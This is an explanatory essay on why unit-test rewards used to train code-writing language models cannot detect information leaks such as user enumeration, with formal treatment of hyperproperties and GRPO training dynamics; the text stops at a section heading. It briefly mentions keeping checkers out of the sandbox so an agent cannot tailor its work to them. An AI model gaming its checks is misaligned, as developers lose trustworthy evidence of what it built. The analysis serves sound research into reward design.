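# Why test-based rewards cannot capture security properties of generated code

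## Unit-test rewards and requirements that compare runs

A unit-test reward is a score that developers use to train language models that write code. The model writes a program, a machine runs it against a set of tests, and the score depends on how many it passes. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that high-scoring programs become more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this a standard recipe for improving language models at code generation.

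Some software requirements concern several executions at once. For example, a website that must not reveal who its customers are should show a visitor the same pages whatever names are in the customer list. Checking this means comparing executions with different customer lists. Computer scientists call a requirement on the whole set of a program's executions a hyperproperty. This one is noninterference, which means that what outsiders can see must not depend on secrets. A unit test checks a single execution, and a unit-test reward adds up the results of such checks.

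### How a model learns from test results

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe a unit test as a collection of test cases, each of which checks that a program produces the expected output for a given input. Programmers often use "unit test" for the single case as well, and for the purposes of a reward the single case is what matters. Training on such tests repeats a short cycle:

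1. The training software picks a task, which becomes the model's prompt. It may be a contest problem in plain English, or a bug report together with the code repository it concerns.
2. The model writes several programs for the same task. Li and colleagues used 64 tasks at a time with 16 programs for each; Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, used 64 tasks with four.
3. Each program runs against the task's tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can do little damage.
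4. The training software turns the test results into a number, the reward.
5. An update to the model's parameters makes programs that scored above the average of their group more likely, and the others less likely.

Li and colleagues went round this cycle 768 times in each of their experiments.

Step 4 comes in two common forms. Let a task have K tests, and let sₖ(y) be 1 if program y passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is the share of tests passed:

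r(y) = (s₁(y) + … + s_K(y)) / K

The pass-rate reward is r(y) itself. The binary reward is 1 if r(y) = 1 and 0 otherwise, so a program that fails one test in fifty gets the same reward of 0 as a program that does not start. Li and colleagues found that the pass-rate reward sped up early learning in their main setting but brought no reliable gain by the end of training. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a single attempt solved 46.4% of the held-out problems after training on the binary reward and 44.2% after training on the pass rate.

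The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements a teaching version of the binary reward in about twenty lines of code. It writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary folder, then runs the tests with pytest, a Python test runner, with a limit of three seconds. The score depends only on how pytest exits, and is 1.0 if it exits without an error and 0.0 otherwise.

Unit-test rewards go back to *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which trained a language model by reinforcement learning, treating each token it wrote as an action. A program received −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed on the tests, −0.3 if it ran but failed at least one test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. A second network learned to predict these outcomes, which gave the model some feedback on parts of a program as well as on the whole. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) objected in *RLTF*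 that CodeRL learned from programs collected beforehand. Their system had the current version of the model write new programs throughout training. They also added a reward that rises with the share of tests passed, from −0.3 for none to 1.0 for all.

Liu and colleagues describe a program that passes every test as one that "can be used without further modification". This is a fair assumption for the programming puzzles on which they measured their results, because a puzzle solution reads an input, prints an answer and handles no secret data. The same scoring has since moved to software that handles secret data.

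By 2026, the model being trained is typically an agent that works inside a repository by issuing commands, editing files and reading the results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from such training, describes a reward of 1 if the repository's test suite passes and 0 otherwise, in a sandbox without internet access. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, where a single production unit serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. DeepSeek's training software scores each attempt using signals such as exit codes, printed output and test pass rates, or using a task-specific checker.

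Developers put much work into making these verdicts reliable. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a set-up for a production coding agent in which the checker enters the sandbox only after the agent has finished and is removed once it has run, so the agent cannot tailor its work to the checker. The KwaiKAT team reports in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that it traced many of its early training failures to the sandbox and cut the rate of faulty feedback from roughly 16% to below 2%. Such measures make the score a more accurate record of whether the tests pass, but they do not determine what the tests check.

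Tests are also seldom the whole reward now. The KwaiKAT team gives the largest part of its reward in full only if the patch passes both the tests that exposed the bug and the tests that passed before the patch. It then subtracts penalties for faults such as garbled text and malformed tool calls, and has a second model judge how the agent diagnosed the bug and verified the repair. The company Cursor, in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), lists succinctness and good engineering practice alongside correctness. None of the KwaiKAT team's listed criteria concerns what information the finished program reveals.

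### A password-reset function

Most websites with user accounts have a "forgot password" form. When someone submits an email address, the site queues an email with a reset link if the address has an account, and it replies to the requester either way. If the reply differs between the two cases, an attacker can submit a long list of addresses and learn which ones have accounts. On the site of a clinic or a dating service, that is already sensitive information. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers from a software security foundation, calls this a user enumeration attack and recommends returning the same message whether or not the account exists.

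Here are two versions of the function, in pseudocode:

```
reset_leaky(email, accounts):
    if email in accounts:
        queue_mail(email)
        return 200, "link sent"
    else:
        return 200, "no such account"

reset_secure(email, accounts):
    if email in accounts:
        queue_mail(email)
    return 200, "if this address has an account, a link is on its way"
```

A web server returns status code 200 when it has handled a request normally. Both versions send the same emails to the same people and differ only in the text of the reply.

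Explaining what is wrong with the first version requires separating public data from secret data. Data are public if the attacker may know or choose them, and secret if he may not learn them. The email address is public because the caller typed it. The reply, including both its status and text, is also public. The account table is secret. The caller cannot see the mail queue, because the mail goes to the owner of the address and the attacker is asking about other people's addresses.

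The observer is the assumed attacker, defined by which outputs and side effects he can see. One can write him as a function that keeps the visible part of what a program does and drops the rest:

obs(status, text, queue) = (status, text)

Whether a program leaks information depends on what an observer can measure. `reset_secure` is secure only against an observer who reads its replies but does not time them. It queues an email only when the account exists, so it may reply slightly later in that case, and an attacker with a precise clock might notice. OWASP therefore also asks for uniform response times, and suggests handing the email to a background process or following the same steps whether or not the account exists.

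### Runs and the requirements on them

A run, or trace, is the record of one execution of a program. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, a paper that the *Journal of Computer Security* printed in 2010, model it as the sequence of states through which the system passes. For a function as simple as the password reset, the inputs and outputs are record enough:

t = (x, s, y), where y = f(x, s)

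Here f is the program, x is the public input (the address), s is the secret input (the account table), and y is the program's entire output (status, text and queued mail). The program is deterministic, so equal inputs give equal outputs. T(f) is the set of all possible runs of f, one for each combination of address and table.

A trace property is a requirement that holds of a program exactly when each of its runs, taken alone, is acceptable. If P is the set of acceptable runs, the program satisfies the requirement when

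T(f) ⊆ P

"The status is always 200" and "no mail goes to any address except the one the caller typed" are both trace properties of the reset function. Many security requirements have this form. Clarkson and Schneider give the examples that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file, and that, under access control, every operation must stay within the rights of whoever requested it. In both cases, one bad run alone proves a violation.

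A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a program's runs, which may relate runs to each other. Mathematically it sits one level higher. It is a collection H of acceptable sets of runs, and the program satisfies it when its own set belongs to the collection:

T(f) ∈ H

Clarkson and Schneider use response times to illustrate the difference between trace properties and hyperproperties. "In each run, the mean response time is below one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Any trace property can also be expressed as a hyperproperty H, which contains every set made up only of acceptable runs. Hyperproperties also apply well outside security. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the example of robustness in engineering,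 which requires that a disturbance not push a system far from the path it would otherwise have taken.

Noninterference is older than the general concept. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced it for computers that users with high and low clearance share. In Finkbeiner's summary, whatever the high user does, the low user must observe exactly what he would have observed without the high user's actions. For a deterministic program with secret and public inputs, the requirement is that runs with equal public inputs have equal public outputs, whatever the secrets:

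for all x, s and s′: obs(f(x, s)) = obs(f(x, s′))

The 1982 version deletes the secret activity, while this formula exchanges one secret for another, but each implies the other when the machine is deterministic. If two runs have the same public inputs, deleting the secret inputs from both leaves two identical runs. So if each original run looks the same to the observer as its stripped version, the two originals must also look the same as each other. In the other direction, the formula covers deletion because "no secret input" is one of the possible secrets. For the reset function, the stripped run is the one with an empty account table.

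A program is leaky if it violates noninterference for the stated secrets and observer. Suppose each program receives the address ana@example.org in two runs, one with a table that contains the address and one with a table that does not. `reset_leaky` answers "link sent" in the first run and "no such account" in the second, which violates noninterference because the public input is the same. `reset_secure` gives the same reply in both runs, as it does for every other address and pair of tables. Neither of the replies from `reset_leaky` is objectionable in itself. A site that told every caller "link sent" would be misleading but would reveal nothing. Whether a run is acceptable depends on what the program does in other runs, so checking one run at a time cannot decide noninterference.

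The formula assumes that the program is deterministic. Clarkson and Schneider describe a nondeterministic system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies one plausible reading of "outputs do not depend on secrets". If the first two options are removed, the system always outputs the secret, even though every remaining run was already a run of the original system. Removing runs can therefore break this property, whereas a program that satisfies a trace property still satisfies it after runs are removed. A version of the two-run formula for nondeterministic systems avoids this problem by rejecting the original system as well, since two of its runs with equal public inputs can have different outputs.

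Hyperproperties also differ in how many runs are needed to show a violation. Two are enough for noninterference, because once an observer has received different replies to the same public input, no further run can undo the violation. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k runs. Noninterference of a deterministic program thus has k = 2, and an ordinary prohibition such as the rule about files and the network has k = 1. Their example for larger k is a system that stores a secret in k shares, which together reveal it, and must never output all of them across its runs. A requirement that the mean response time over all runs be below a second is not k-safety for any k, because however slow the runs so far, enough fast ones can still bring the mean under the limit.

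### Two tests that both versions pass

A developer who wants a model to write the reset function needs tests for it. Two obvious tests are a reset request for a known address and a reset request for an unknown address. In the pseudocode below, `reset` stands for whichever version is under test, and each test starts with an empty mail queue.

```
test_known_address:
    accounts = {"ana@example.org"}
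    status, text = reset("ana@example.org", accounts)
    assert status == 200
    assert number_of_queued_mails() == 1

test_unknown_address:
    accounts = {"ana@example.org"}
    status, text = reset("bo@example.org", accounts)
    assert status == 200
    assert number_of_queued_mails() == 0
```

These are sensible tests. They cover both branches of the function, and they would catch a version that crashes on unknown addresses, forgets the mail, or sends mail to strangers. They do not prescribe the text of the reply, since many wordings would serve and a test that insisted on one of them would fail good programs. The two versions produce the following results:

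| Version | Known address | Unknown address | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reset_leaky` | 200, "link sent", one mail | 200, "no such account", no mail | 2 of 2 |
| `reset_secure` | 200, neutral reply, one mail | 200, neutral reply, no mail | 2 of 2 |

Both versions therefore earn the same reward on every scale described above: 1 as a binary reward, 1 as a pass rate, and +1.0 under the scheme of Le and colleagues. Exposing the leak takes a pair of runs with the same address and different account tables, which is the comparison noninterference requires. The suite's two tests instead use different addresses with the same table.

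## What a test verdict can and cannot show about security

The two tests for the password-reset function do not distinguish the leaky version from the secure one, and adding more tests of the same kind cannot help. If each test checks one run, and the suite accepts every secure program, then it must accept `reset_leaky` too. This is true for any number of tests, even if each one checks the account table and the mail queue along with the reply.

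### Why single-run tests cannot isolate the leak

The proof needs two more versions of the function. Both queue mail correctly, and each gives every caller the same reply:

```
always_sent(email, accounts):
    if email in accounts:
        queue_mail(email)
    return 200, "link sent"

always_none(email, accounts):
    if email in accounts:
        queue_mail(email)
    return 200, "no such account"
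```

Both satisfy noninterference for an observer who reads the status and the text, because neither ever changes. Now compare them with `reset_leaky`, input by input. If the address has an account, `reset_leaky` queues one mail and replies "link sent", exactly as `always_sent` does on that input. If the address has no account, `reset_leaky` queues nothing and replies "no such account", exactly as `always_none` does. Every run of the leaky program is therefore also a run of a secure one:

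T(reset_leaky) ⊆ T(always_sent) ∪ T(always_none)

If a single-run check passes both secure programs, always_sent and always_none, it accepts every run that either program can produce. Each run of reset_leaky is also a run of one of those two programs, so the check passes the leaky program as well.

The proof works equally well when both secure programs give harmless replies, so it does not depend on `always_none`, which tells account holders that they have no account. One secure program could always answer "if this address has an account, a link is on its way", and the other could always answer "request received, please check your inbox". A leaky program can use one wording for known addresses and the other for unknown ones. An attacker can learn which wording means what by first trying their own address.

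Partial credit does not escape the problem either. Let `reset_swapped` reply "no such account" to known addresses and "link sent" to unknown ones, which reveals just as much as `reset_leaky`. On any given input, the two leaky programs between them produce the same two runs as the two secure programs. Any reward R that adds up scores for separate runs, such as the pass rate, therefore satisfies

R(reset_leaky) + R(reset_swapped) = R(always_sent) + R(always_none)

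At least one of the leaky programs scores no lower than the average of the secure pair, however the designer weights the tests.

Noninterference is one case of a general pattern. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) that for every k there is a requirement that k + 1 observations can refute and k cannot. Their example is the claim that an unknown curve is a circle. Three points that do not lie on a line cannot refute this claim, because some circle passes through them, but a fourth point can.

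### The number of runs, sampling and observation

The proof concerns one limit of testing, the number of runs a verdict is based on. Two other limits are easy to confuse with it but need different remedies. A test suite covers only a sample of the inputs, and a test records only some of a program's effects.

One run of `reset_leaky` cannot show that the program leaks, because a secure program could have produced the same run. Two runs with the same address but different account tables can show the leak, so replacing single-run tests with paired-run tests removes this limit. Kinder's *Hypertesting* calls a test made of k runs a k-hypertest. A failing k-hypertest proves that the program violates the requirement, while a passing one gives only some confidence that the program meets it.

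**Sampling.** Paired runs still cover only some inputs. If a version of the reset function gives neutral replies to everyone except people with addresses at one clinic, it will pass paired tests on other addresses. Tests of trace properties have the same difficulty. A function that copies reset mails to a stranger whenever the address begins with "zz" will pass any suite that has no such address. If a program goes wrong on one input in 10,000, a hundred random tests will miss the fault about 99% of the time.

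The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His reason was that programs have too many inputs to try. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove a stronger statement, which holds even for infinitely many tests. They divide requirements according to what happens when a system gains or loses possible behaviours:

- A prohibition, such as "no mail goes to strangers", stays satisfied when a system loses behaviours.
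- An obligation, such as "the function is able to send a mail", stays satisfied when a system gains behaviours.

Black-box tests can show that a program has broken a prohibition or met an obligation, but they cannot show that it will never break the prohibition or never meet the obligation. No matter how many runs a tester observes, the program could still do something forbidden in another run. The two-run formula for noninterference is a prohibition, so testing pairs of runs can show that a program violates it but not that the program satisfies it.

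This argument allows for programs that respond differently to the same input. Developers usually assume during testing that a program will respond the same way each time. If the mail queue is empty in `test_known_address`, the developer concludes that the function does not send the mail. But a nondeterministic function might send it on the next attempt, so the developer has to know from another source, such as the code, that the function is deterministic.

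A test cannot detect a difference it does not record, however many times it runs. A paired test that compares only the replies will miss the timing difference in `reset_secure`. Another version might give neutral replies but write "reset requested for unknown address" to a log that an outside contractor can read. A test can detect this only by reading the log.

One way to handle timing is to record the program's steps instead of measuring how long they take. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes a popular policy of this kind for cryptographic code, called constant-time. It assumes that the attacker learns the condition of every branch and the address of every memory access. In some versions, the attacker also learns the size of the numbers used by arithmetic instructions whose duration varies. The policy is noninterference with this information added to the public outputs.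 `reset_secure` violates it because the branch condition `email in accounts` depends on the secret table.

### Requirements sorted by the runs that refute them

A test can refute only some trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider use the established notion of a safety property, which rules out some "bad thing" that is observable in finite time and that nothing afterwards can undo. Mail sent to a stranger is one example. Trace safety here means a trace property that is also a safety property, and a single run in which the bad thing happens refutes it.

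"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a trace property too, but not a safety property, because the answer may still come however long a tester has waited. Test suites avoid this problem by setting a time limit. "Every request gets an answer within three seconds" is a trace safety property, because once three seconds have passed without an answer, a later answer cannot undo the violation.

k-safety extends the idea from one run to k runs, and noninterference for deterministic programs has k = 2. Some requirements need finitely many runs to refute but have no fixed limit on how many. Clarkson and Schneider's rule against outputting every share of a secret becomes one if it covers secrets split into any number of shares. Refuting it for a secret with a hundred shares can take a hundred runs, and there is always a secret with more.

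Nondeterministic programs are harder to check with the two-run formula. Suppose the reset function adds a random ticket number to its neutral reply, such as "request 48213 received". Two runs with the same address but different tables will usually show different numbers. The formula counts this as a violation, although the numbers are unrelated to the accounts.

Generalized noninterference was designed for such programs. It requires that any combination of public input and reply that is possible with one secret also be possible with every other secret:

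for all runs t₁ and t₂ there exists a run t₃ with secret(t₃) = secret(t₁), public(t₃) = public(t₂) and obs(t₃) = obs(t₂)

For the reset function, t₁ supplies an account table, and t₂ supplies an address and the reply it received. The program must have some run that combines all three. So if ticket 48213 can appear when Ana has an account, it must also be able to appear when she has none.

Finite testing generally neither confirms nor refutes a requirement of this "for all, there exists" form. Suppose a tester has seen ticket 48213 with one table and not yet with another. The requirement may still hold, since the missing run may be the next one. Even if every run so far has a partner, the next run may lack one. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, explain the same difficulty with initial-state opacity, which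 requires every run to look, to people who see only public information, like some run that began in a public state. A monitor that only watches the system can never report a violation of this requirement.

Extra knowledge about the system can change this. Chalupa and colleagues give the monitor a function that constructs every run that could have begun in a public state, and possibly some that could not. If none of the constructed runs matches what the monitor has seen, no real run matches either, and the monitor can report a violation. A complete model of the system also helps. Finkbeiner reports that algorithms can decide generalized noninterference for finite-state systems, although this requires more computation than the two-run formula.

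A tester who controls the random number generator can more simply give both runs the same seed. If each seed gives the same reply for every table, the program satisfies generalized noninterference. This test is stricter than necessary for some programs. For example, a program might toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip a secret bit before publishing it. It fails the test because the output depends on the secret once the coin toss is fixed, but an observer who cannot see the coin learns nothing about the secret.

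Generalized noninterference is also too weak for many purposes, because it concerns only which replies are possible, not how likely they are. A reset function that gives the correct reply about an account 99 times in 100, and the wrong one otherwise, satisfies it because both replies are possible with every table. An attacker who asks three or four times can still be almost certain of the answer.

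### Which common weaknesses need a comparison of runs

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The table below sorts five familiar types using the definitions above, applied to deterministic programs.

| Weakness | Requirement that it violates | Class | What a test must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as buffer overflows | The program uses only memory that belongs to the object it is handling | Trace safety | Memory accesses |
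| SQL injection | User input enters a database query only as a value, never as part of the command | Trace safety | Queries sent to the database |
| Path traversal | The program opens only files inside a given folder | Trace safety | Names of opened files |
| Observable response differences (CWE-204) | Equal public inputs get equal replies, whatever the secrets | 2-safety | The replies of both runs |
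| Timing differences (CWE-208) | The time to answer does not depend on secrets | 2-safety, if one counts steps | The steps or times of both runs |

Many of the most famous weaknesses can therefore be detected without comparing runs. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers' memory because the program read past the end of a buffer. One run on a malformed message is enough to show that the program breaks the rule against such reads, provided that a tool records memory accesses.

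A unit-test reward can in principle penalise all the trace-safety weaknesses in the table, provided the tests include inputs that trigger them and record the resulting behaviour. For example, a version of the reset function that looks up accounts by pasting the email address into an SQL command would pass both tests from the earlier suite, because neither submits an address that contains SQL. A third test that submits a hostile address and records the resulting query would catch the flaw. When a reward misses SQL injection, the tests are incomplete, and the impossibility proof does not explain the failure.

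The proof applies in full to response differences. The table also assumes that the site has no reason to reveal the secret. A registration form that displays "this address is already taken" reveals it on purpose, so a requirement for the form has to allow such disclosures.

A single run can reveal some cryptographic mistakes but not others. Kinder mentions the email plugin Enigmail, which sometimes sent unencrypted messages to recipients in the BCC field. One such message is enough to show the fault. He also describes the chat program Cryptocat, which mistook a string of decimal digits for an array of bytes and so drew its keys from a much smaller set than intended. Any single key looked acceptable. The fault was in the distribution of keys over many runs, and even two runs would not normally reveal it.

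### Single-run checks that do catch the leak

A test can catch `reset_leaky` in a single run if it prescribes the exact reply:

```
assert text == "if this address has an account, a link is on its way"
```

`reset_leaky` fails this assertion on every address. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only checks that accept all secure programs, because this assertion rejects `always_sent`, `always_none` and every other secure program with different wording.

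The general principle is that a deterministic program satisfies noninterference exactly when some function g predicts its visible output from the public input alone:

there exists g such that, for all x and s, obs(f(x, s)) = g(x)

If some function g gives the program's visible output from the public input x alone, then two runs with equal public inputs have equal visible outputs. Conversely, if the program is secure, one can pick any secret s₀ and define g(x) as obs(f(x, s₀)), the visible output of the program f on x and s₀. A test author who fixes the exact reply chooses one particular g. For that g, "the visible output is g(x)" is a trace property, and it is stronger than noninterference, which requires only that some such g exist.

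Prescribing the exact output is an easy and sensible solution for the reset function, so long as the task description states the wording. Otherwise, secure programs that return different wording get a reward of zero. A test author can easily fix one sentence, but would struggle to write down the correct page for every search on a medical website. The prescribed output must also cover everything the observer sees. A test that checks only the text will pass a program that returns the right sentence with status 200 for known addresses and 404 for unknown ones. Even with the full output prescribed, the program may behave differently on addresses that no test contains.

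Other single-run checks look inside the program. Dynamic taint analysis marks secret data and follows the marks through a run, raising an alarm if they reach a public output. Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella (2024), in *Hypertesting of Programs*, show with a small example why this rejects some secure programs. In simplified form, the program is:

```
if key == 0:
    log = key + 5
else:
    log = 5
```

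Here `key` is secret and `log` is public. The final value of `log` is 5 in every run, so the program reveals nothing. But the analysis may raise an alarm because one branch computes `log` from `key`.

The difficulty remains even if a test records every executed step, because the proof extends to such records. Suppose we rewrite `always_sent` with two branches, like `reset_leaky`, but have both return "link sent". On a known address, the rewritten program executes the same steps as `reset_leaky` and produces the same values. We can likewise rewrite `always_none` to match `reset_leaky` on an unknown address. A check based only on the executed steps of one run must therefore either accept the leaky program or reject one of these secure ones. Avoiding both errors requires examining the branch that the program did not take, either in the code or through another run.

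### Small domains and "testable" policies

If a program has few possible inputs, a tester can run it on all of them. With three possible addresses, there are eight possible account tables and so 24 combinations of address and table. If the program is deterministic and keeps no memory between calls, running all 24 combinations and comparing the eight replies to each address settles whether it satisfies noninterference for the chosen observer. The comparison is necessary because a check that judged each run separately would still accept `reset_leaky`. This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of addresses grows, with about 21 million combinations for twenty addresses and about 44 trillion for forty.

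Another class of policies in the literature, testable hypersafety, is a smaller exception than its name suggests. Ngo, Massacci and colleagues define it in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* for deterministic programs that receive a stream of inputs and answer each one. An observation is a finite set of input and output records from a program. It is bad if only programs that violate the policy can produce it. A policy is testable if an algorithm can decide whether any observation is bad.

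Noninterference is testable in this sense. The algorithm checks the runs so far for two records, or beginnings of records, with the same public inputs and different public outputs. Such a pair proves that the program violates noninterference, but the algorithm can't confirm that a program complies, because the next pair of runs may still reveal a leak.

Ngo and colleagues also give a policy that lacks this property. It requires a program to print the successive steps of some computation and never run out of steps. If the program starts on a computation that will eventually end, it is certain to violate the policy, so its first output is already bad. But recognising such outputs would require an algorithm that can tell whether any given computation ends, and no such algorithm exists.

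No procedure can decide noninterference for every program, whether by running tests or by reading code. A program that carries out an arbitrary computation and then prints a secret leaks the secret if and only if the computation ends. A procedure that could decide noninterference for every program could therefore also decide whether any computation ends, which is impossible.

Testability does make it possible to enforce a policy while the program runs. Ngo and colleagues prove that, for any testable hypersafety policy that at least one program satisfies, there is a wrapper that forces every program to comply and leaves compliant programs unchanged. For noninterference, the wrapper compares each run with a second run that lacks the secret inputs. A wrapper around the reset function could call it once with the real account table to send the mail, and once with an empty table to get the reply.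 The caller would then always get the reply for an unknown address. This would make even `reset_leaky` safe against an observer who reads replies, without any verdict on the function itself.

### How a loose specification lets a leak in

Developers often leave details of a program open on purpose. A specification for the reset function might say: return status 200 with a short message, and queue a reset mail exactly when the address has an account. Let S be the set of all runs that fit this description. It contains every possible short message for every address and table. A program meets the specification if

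T(f) ⊆ S

Computer scientists call such a program a refinement of the specification. It fixes choices that the specification left open and adds no behaviour outside S. Both `reset_secure` and `reset_leaky` are refinements of S.

The specification S satisfies generalized noninterference when treated as a nondeterministic program that picks any short message, because every message is possible with every table. The leak arises when a programmer makes the choice of message depend on the secret. `reset_leaky` chooses its message according to whether the address is in the account table, and S does not forbid this.

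Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves a requirement exactly when removing runs can never violate it. Trace properties and the two-run formula for noninterference meet this condition, but generalized noninterference does not, because removing one run can leave another without the matching run that the requirement calls for.

Every refinement of a specification that satisfies the two-run formula is secure, but such a specification permits only one visible reply for each public input. Writing one means choosing the function g in advance, with the drawbacks described above. The alternative is to leave the wording of the reply open and check noninterference separately on each finished program. A test suite that leaves the wording open is itself a loose specification, so passing it cannot replace that check.

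Compilers raise the same problem at a lower level. A compiler is correct, in the usual sense, if the machine code it produces is a refinement of the source program. Barthe notes that this kind of correctness does not preserve security properties, and that there are documented cases of compilers failing to preserve them. For example, a compiler may turn branch-free source code into machine code that branches on a secret, so that the outputs stay the same but the running time now depends on the secret. If an observer can measure time, the designer has to check the compiled program as well as the source code.

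## What training on unit-test verdicts does to insecure programs

Before reinforcement learning starts, some of a language model's attempts at the password-reset function are leaky, some are secure, and some fail the tests. Training changes how often it writes each kind. A unit-test reward makes working programs more common, but it gives `reset_leaky` and `reset_secure` the same score, so it does not determine how much of the increase goes to each.

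### One update on a group of eight

The last step of the training cycle makes programs that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. A common way to compute this update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each program an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight reset functions, and four of them pass the two tests. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5.

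| Kind of program | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, passes the tests | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Secure, passes the tests | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Fails the tests | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces each passing program equally, but three of the four passing programs are leaky. A toy model shows the size of the effect. It has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each kind of program, and the probability of each kind is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The starting probabilities match the group: 37.5% leaky, 12.5% secure and 50% failing. A gradient step of size 0.4 adds 0.15 to the leaky logit and 0.05 to the secure one, and subtracts 0.2 from the failing one. The probability of a leaky program rises to 44.6%, and that of a secure one to 13.5%. The leaky gain is about seven times as large, and the ratio of leaky to secure programs rises from 3 to 3.3.

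A real model has billions of parameters that affect all its programs at once, so these exact figures will not apply to it. But the update still reinforces more examples of whichever kind of working program is more common.

If all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A model that has learned to write only working reset functions therefore learns nothing more from this task, even if every function leaks.

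Weighting some tests more heavily does not help. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, object to the plain pass rate because a hundred trivial tests can outweigh one hard test. Their method groups programs that pass the same tests, then gives more weight to tests that fewer programs pass. `reset_leaky` and `reset_secure` would fall into the same group and earn the same reward under any weights, because they pass the same tests.

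### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over programs y that the trained model π writes, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given task, the best possible model is

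π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can substitute π* into the objective and rewrite it as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero.

For any two programs a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

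If two programs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays the same as before training. In the example, the optimum still has three leaky programs for each secure one, so a KL penalty counteracts the small shift from 3 to 3.3 in the toy update.

Training can produce many more leaky programs even if the ratio of leaky to secure ones stays the same. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 instead of 0 multiplies a program's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Failing programs, previously half of all attempts, nearly disappear. Someone who asks the trained model for a reset function now gets a leaky one 75% of the time, up from 37.5%, and a secure one 25% of the time, up from 12.5%.

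The ratio changes if the tests favour one kind. Suppose a developer who wants helpful error messages expands the suite to five tests, one of which requires the reply "no such account" for unknown addresses. `reset_leaky` passes all five and earns a pass rate of 1.0. `reset_secure` passes four and earns 0.8. With β = 0.1, the ratio shifts towards leaky programs by a factor of

exp((1.0 − 0.8)/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4

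There are now about 22 leaky programs for each secure one, so about 4% of the programs are secure. Under a binary reward, the secure program would earn 0 for failing one test, and the factor would be about 22,000. A test that required the neutral reply instead would shift the ratio in favor of secure programs.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares penalties of different strengths and reports that a stronger penalty keeps the model's output closer to human writing but limits the gain in reward. Some developers leave the penalty out (β = 0). Every mixture of fully passing programs then receives the maximum expected reward, whether all of them leak or none do. The mixture the model ends up with depends on its starting point, the programs it samples and the way its parameters link one task to another.

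Chance matters more when either secure or insecure programs are rare. If 12.5% of a model's programs are secure, about a third of its groups of eight contain no secure program. In those groups, any program that training makes more likely is insecure.

### Errors that exist before training

This does not mean that training creates leaks. If both kinds pass, a model that writes 99 secure reset functions for each leaky one keeps that ratio at the KL optimum. A prompt that mentions user enumeration can make secure versions more common from the start. Any other part of the reward that distinguishes the two programs, such as a reviewer's score, can make their total rewards unequal.

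An experiment with ordinary bugs supports this caution. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) calls a test suite "leaky" if it lets wrong programs through. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 250 short Python exercises, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. One arm used the exercises' original tests for the reward, about three per exercise, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per exercise. Zhang counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

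False positives and correct programs earned the same reward in the first arm, just as leaky and secure reset functions do. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so those groups reinforced only programs that the extra tests rejected. Even so, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the range of chance. Zhang trained two more models in the same way, and the share of false positives did not grow in one and fell in the other.

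Most of the errors also appeared before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, these programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the false positives from training did. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made and did not introduce new ones.

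The experiment covers 400 training steps on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and longer training might give different results. About half of the false positives in the main experiment were real bugs, and the rest came from causes such as faulty extra tests and time limits. A larger suite of ordinary tests can catch bugs that a smaller one misses, but it cannot catch the leak in `reset_leaky` without also rejecting secure programs.

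### Code security before and after training on tests

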